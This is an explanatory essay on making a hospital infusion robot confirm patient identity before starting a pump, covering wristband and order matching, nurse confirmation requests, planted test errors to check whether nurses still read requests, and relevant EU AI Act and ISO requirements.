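The robot should scan Mr. Brandt's wristband and the label on the bag, then look up the current order for that bag. It should start the pump only if all three carry the same record number. The check uses neither the bed number nor the robot's estimate of its position. At the end of the runs by Jena and colleagues, the robot's position estimate was off by a median of 6.7 cm and in one case by 43.2 cm. Errors this small would not confuse beds three metres apart, but even a perfect estimate would identify only the bed, not the patient.

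The wristband may be wrong, so a second identifier helps most if it comes from a different source. The robot should ask "What is your name and date of birth?" and compare the reply with the order. If the patient is asleep or confused, a nurse can compare the patient's face with a photograph in the record. If neither check is possible, the result is "unknown" and the pump stays locked.

The robot also needs to check that the band is on a wrist, because nurses in the barcode studies stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs and carts. It could accept a code only if its camera detects the code on a band around the patient's arm, though nobody seems to have tested this on a ward.

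Reading the band can itself cause problems if the robot has to move a blanket or turn the patient's arm. In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) study robots that learn about objects by handling them, for example by pushing a mug to see whether it moves. The push also shifts the mug, so the robot has to look again before it continues. After moving an arm with a drip in it, the ward robot would need to check the drip line as well as the name.

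### Who judges, and at what moment

Code should compare the record numbers and control the pump's lock. Yuan and Holladay's method is one way to build this. For each relevant property, the robot records whether it has done the test and whether the result was positive, so it can distinguish "not tested" from "tested and failed". Any action that depends on the property requires a positive result, so the planner has to put the test first.

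Yuan and Holladay's robot assumes while planning that each test will succeed, and it learns the result only when it performs the test. The pump's lock must therefore depend on the result of the actual scan, never on the one assumed in the plan. Yuan and Holladay also treat every completed test as correct, which is reasonable for checking whether a pen writes but too optimistic for scanning a wristband.

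The scan should come after the robot has hung the bag, for the same reason as with nerve blocks. *Physical AI* likewise advises verifying identity and resolving doubts before any irreversible step, while correction is still possible. The lock should clear the match if the robot leaves the bedside, if anyone changes the bag or if a minute passes. The one-minute limit is a guess that a hospital would have to adjust. A movement check such as VISA can run as well, but it can't verify the name on the bag.

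The robot should ask a nurse only about cases that code can't settle. The request shouldn't contain the expected answer, so "Who is in bed 4?" is better than "Is this Mrs. Lind?". The nurse should enter the record number from the patient's wristband, because in the trial of electronic orders, typing an identifying fact prevented more errors than clicking. If the wristband is missing in an emergency, the nurse can take over and start the pump by hand, which leaves the decision with someone who can see the patient.

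### When the answer is no, or nobody answers

If the numbers differ, the robot should take down the bag, report both numbers and ask where Mrs. Lind is. It may scan an unreadable band once more, but it needs a firm limit on retries. In five of the runs by Jena and colleagues, a model repeated the same failed call, up to 38 times, until it had used up its allowance. A robot that did this at a bedside would block the bed and fill the nurse's screen with requests.

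If nobody answers, the pump stays off. Mrs. Lind may be waiting for the drug, so the robot should begin early enough to allow for a slow reply. Suppose her old bag will run out in 40 minutes and nurses nearly always answer within 15. The robot should make its check more than 15 minutes before the bag runs out, and preferably much sooner. It could call a second nurse after 3 minutes without a reply and the nurse in charge after 6. These times are proposals, and each ward would need its own. If even a short interruption of a drug is dangerous, a nurse should be at the bedside when the robot changes the bag.

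The time limits also have to hold during a widespread failure. If a network failure stops every robot from looking up orders, they will all request help at once, as Waymo's cars did. The hospital then needs a quick way to take the robots off infusion work and tell nurses which bags are still due.

### How to detect a ritual

The most direct way to find out whether nurses still read the requests is to send some that are wrong. A planted request might show different numbers on the wristband and the label, while the pump stays locked whatever the nurse answers. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was a test.

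The evidence that planted errors keep people alert comes mainly from the laboratory, where Wolfe's group found that short periods with many targets helped volunteers find rare ones later. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports the more modest use of measuring people's attention, since it didn't try to improve it. A hospital can be fairly confident that planted errors will show when a check has become a ritual, but less confident that they will make people attentive again.

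A handful of planted errors is too few to show that nurses catch them reliably. *Physical AI* notes that after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Nurses who catch all of 20 planted errors may still be missing one in seven. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to catch about 60 in a row. A ward that handles 200 requests a week and plants errors in 2% of them would need 15 weeks to plant that many.

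Planted errors can also do harm, because a nurse who has seen many of them may dismiss a real mismatch as another test. Real and planted requests should therefore look identical, and the nurse should learn which kind a request was only after answering it. The hospital should also test the machine by hanging a dummy bag with the wrong number and checking that the pump stays locked.

Answer times are easier to collect because the system records them anyway. A nurse can't compare two long record numbers in half a second, so a cluster of answers that fast suggests people aren't reading. Slower answers are only weak evidence that people are reading, since the nurse may have been doing something else. The hospital can check its cutoff for quick answers by seeing whether answers faster than the cutoff miss more of the planted errors.

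Override rates are most useful when staff record the reason for each override. If most are due to missing or unreadable wristbands, as in the barcode study by Koppel and colleagues, the ward needs better wristbands more than another training session. A rate near zero is not reassuring by itself, because people who approve everything have no reason to override the check.

The designer can also use these measurements to find the actual catch rate. If it turns out to be 30% instead of 90%, the check on the €100,000 infusion is still worth its cost, because it prevents €30 of expected harm for €3. But seven out of ten wrong infusions would get through, so the hospital would need to repair the check.

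### What law and standards require

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system for remote biometric identification may not act on the system's identification of a person until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An example of remote biometric identification is finding a person's name by comparing a camera image with a database of faces. Police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

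The rule does not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems.

The rule would not cover the infusion robot as described, because scanning a wristband is not biometric identification. The rule also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. But if the robot searched a database of all patients' faces to work out who was in bed 4, without the patient taking part, the hospital would probably need two people to confirm every match. The requirement that they do so "separately" would then be very important, because nurses in the Sydney study rarely made the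 independent checks their hospital's policy required.

Other duties depend on what kind of product the robot is. A robot that starts infusions would probably count as a medical device. According to Cuatrecasas, the Act's high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI built into such regulated products on 2 August 2028. A robot that only carries supplies is more likely to count as machinery. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission can add safety requirements for AI under that regulation instead.

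Robot safety standards deal mostly with physical injury. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, covers hazards such as collisions and crushing. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, also requires designers to keep wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk, but it includes no procedure for identifying a patient.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify foreseeable hazards, which for this robot would include treating the wrong patient. They must then consider a safer design first, followed by protective measures, and finally warnings and training. Under this order, locking the pump until the record numbers match is preferable to showing an on-screen message that asks the nurse to be careful.
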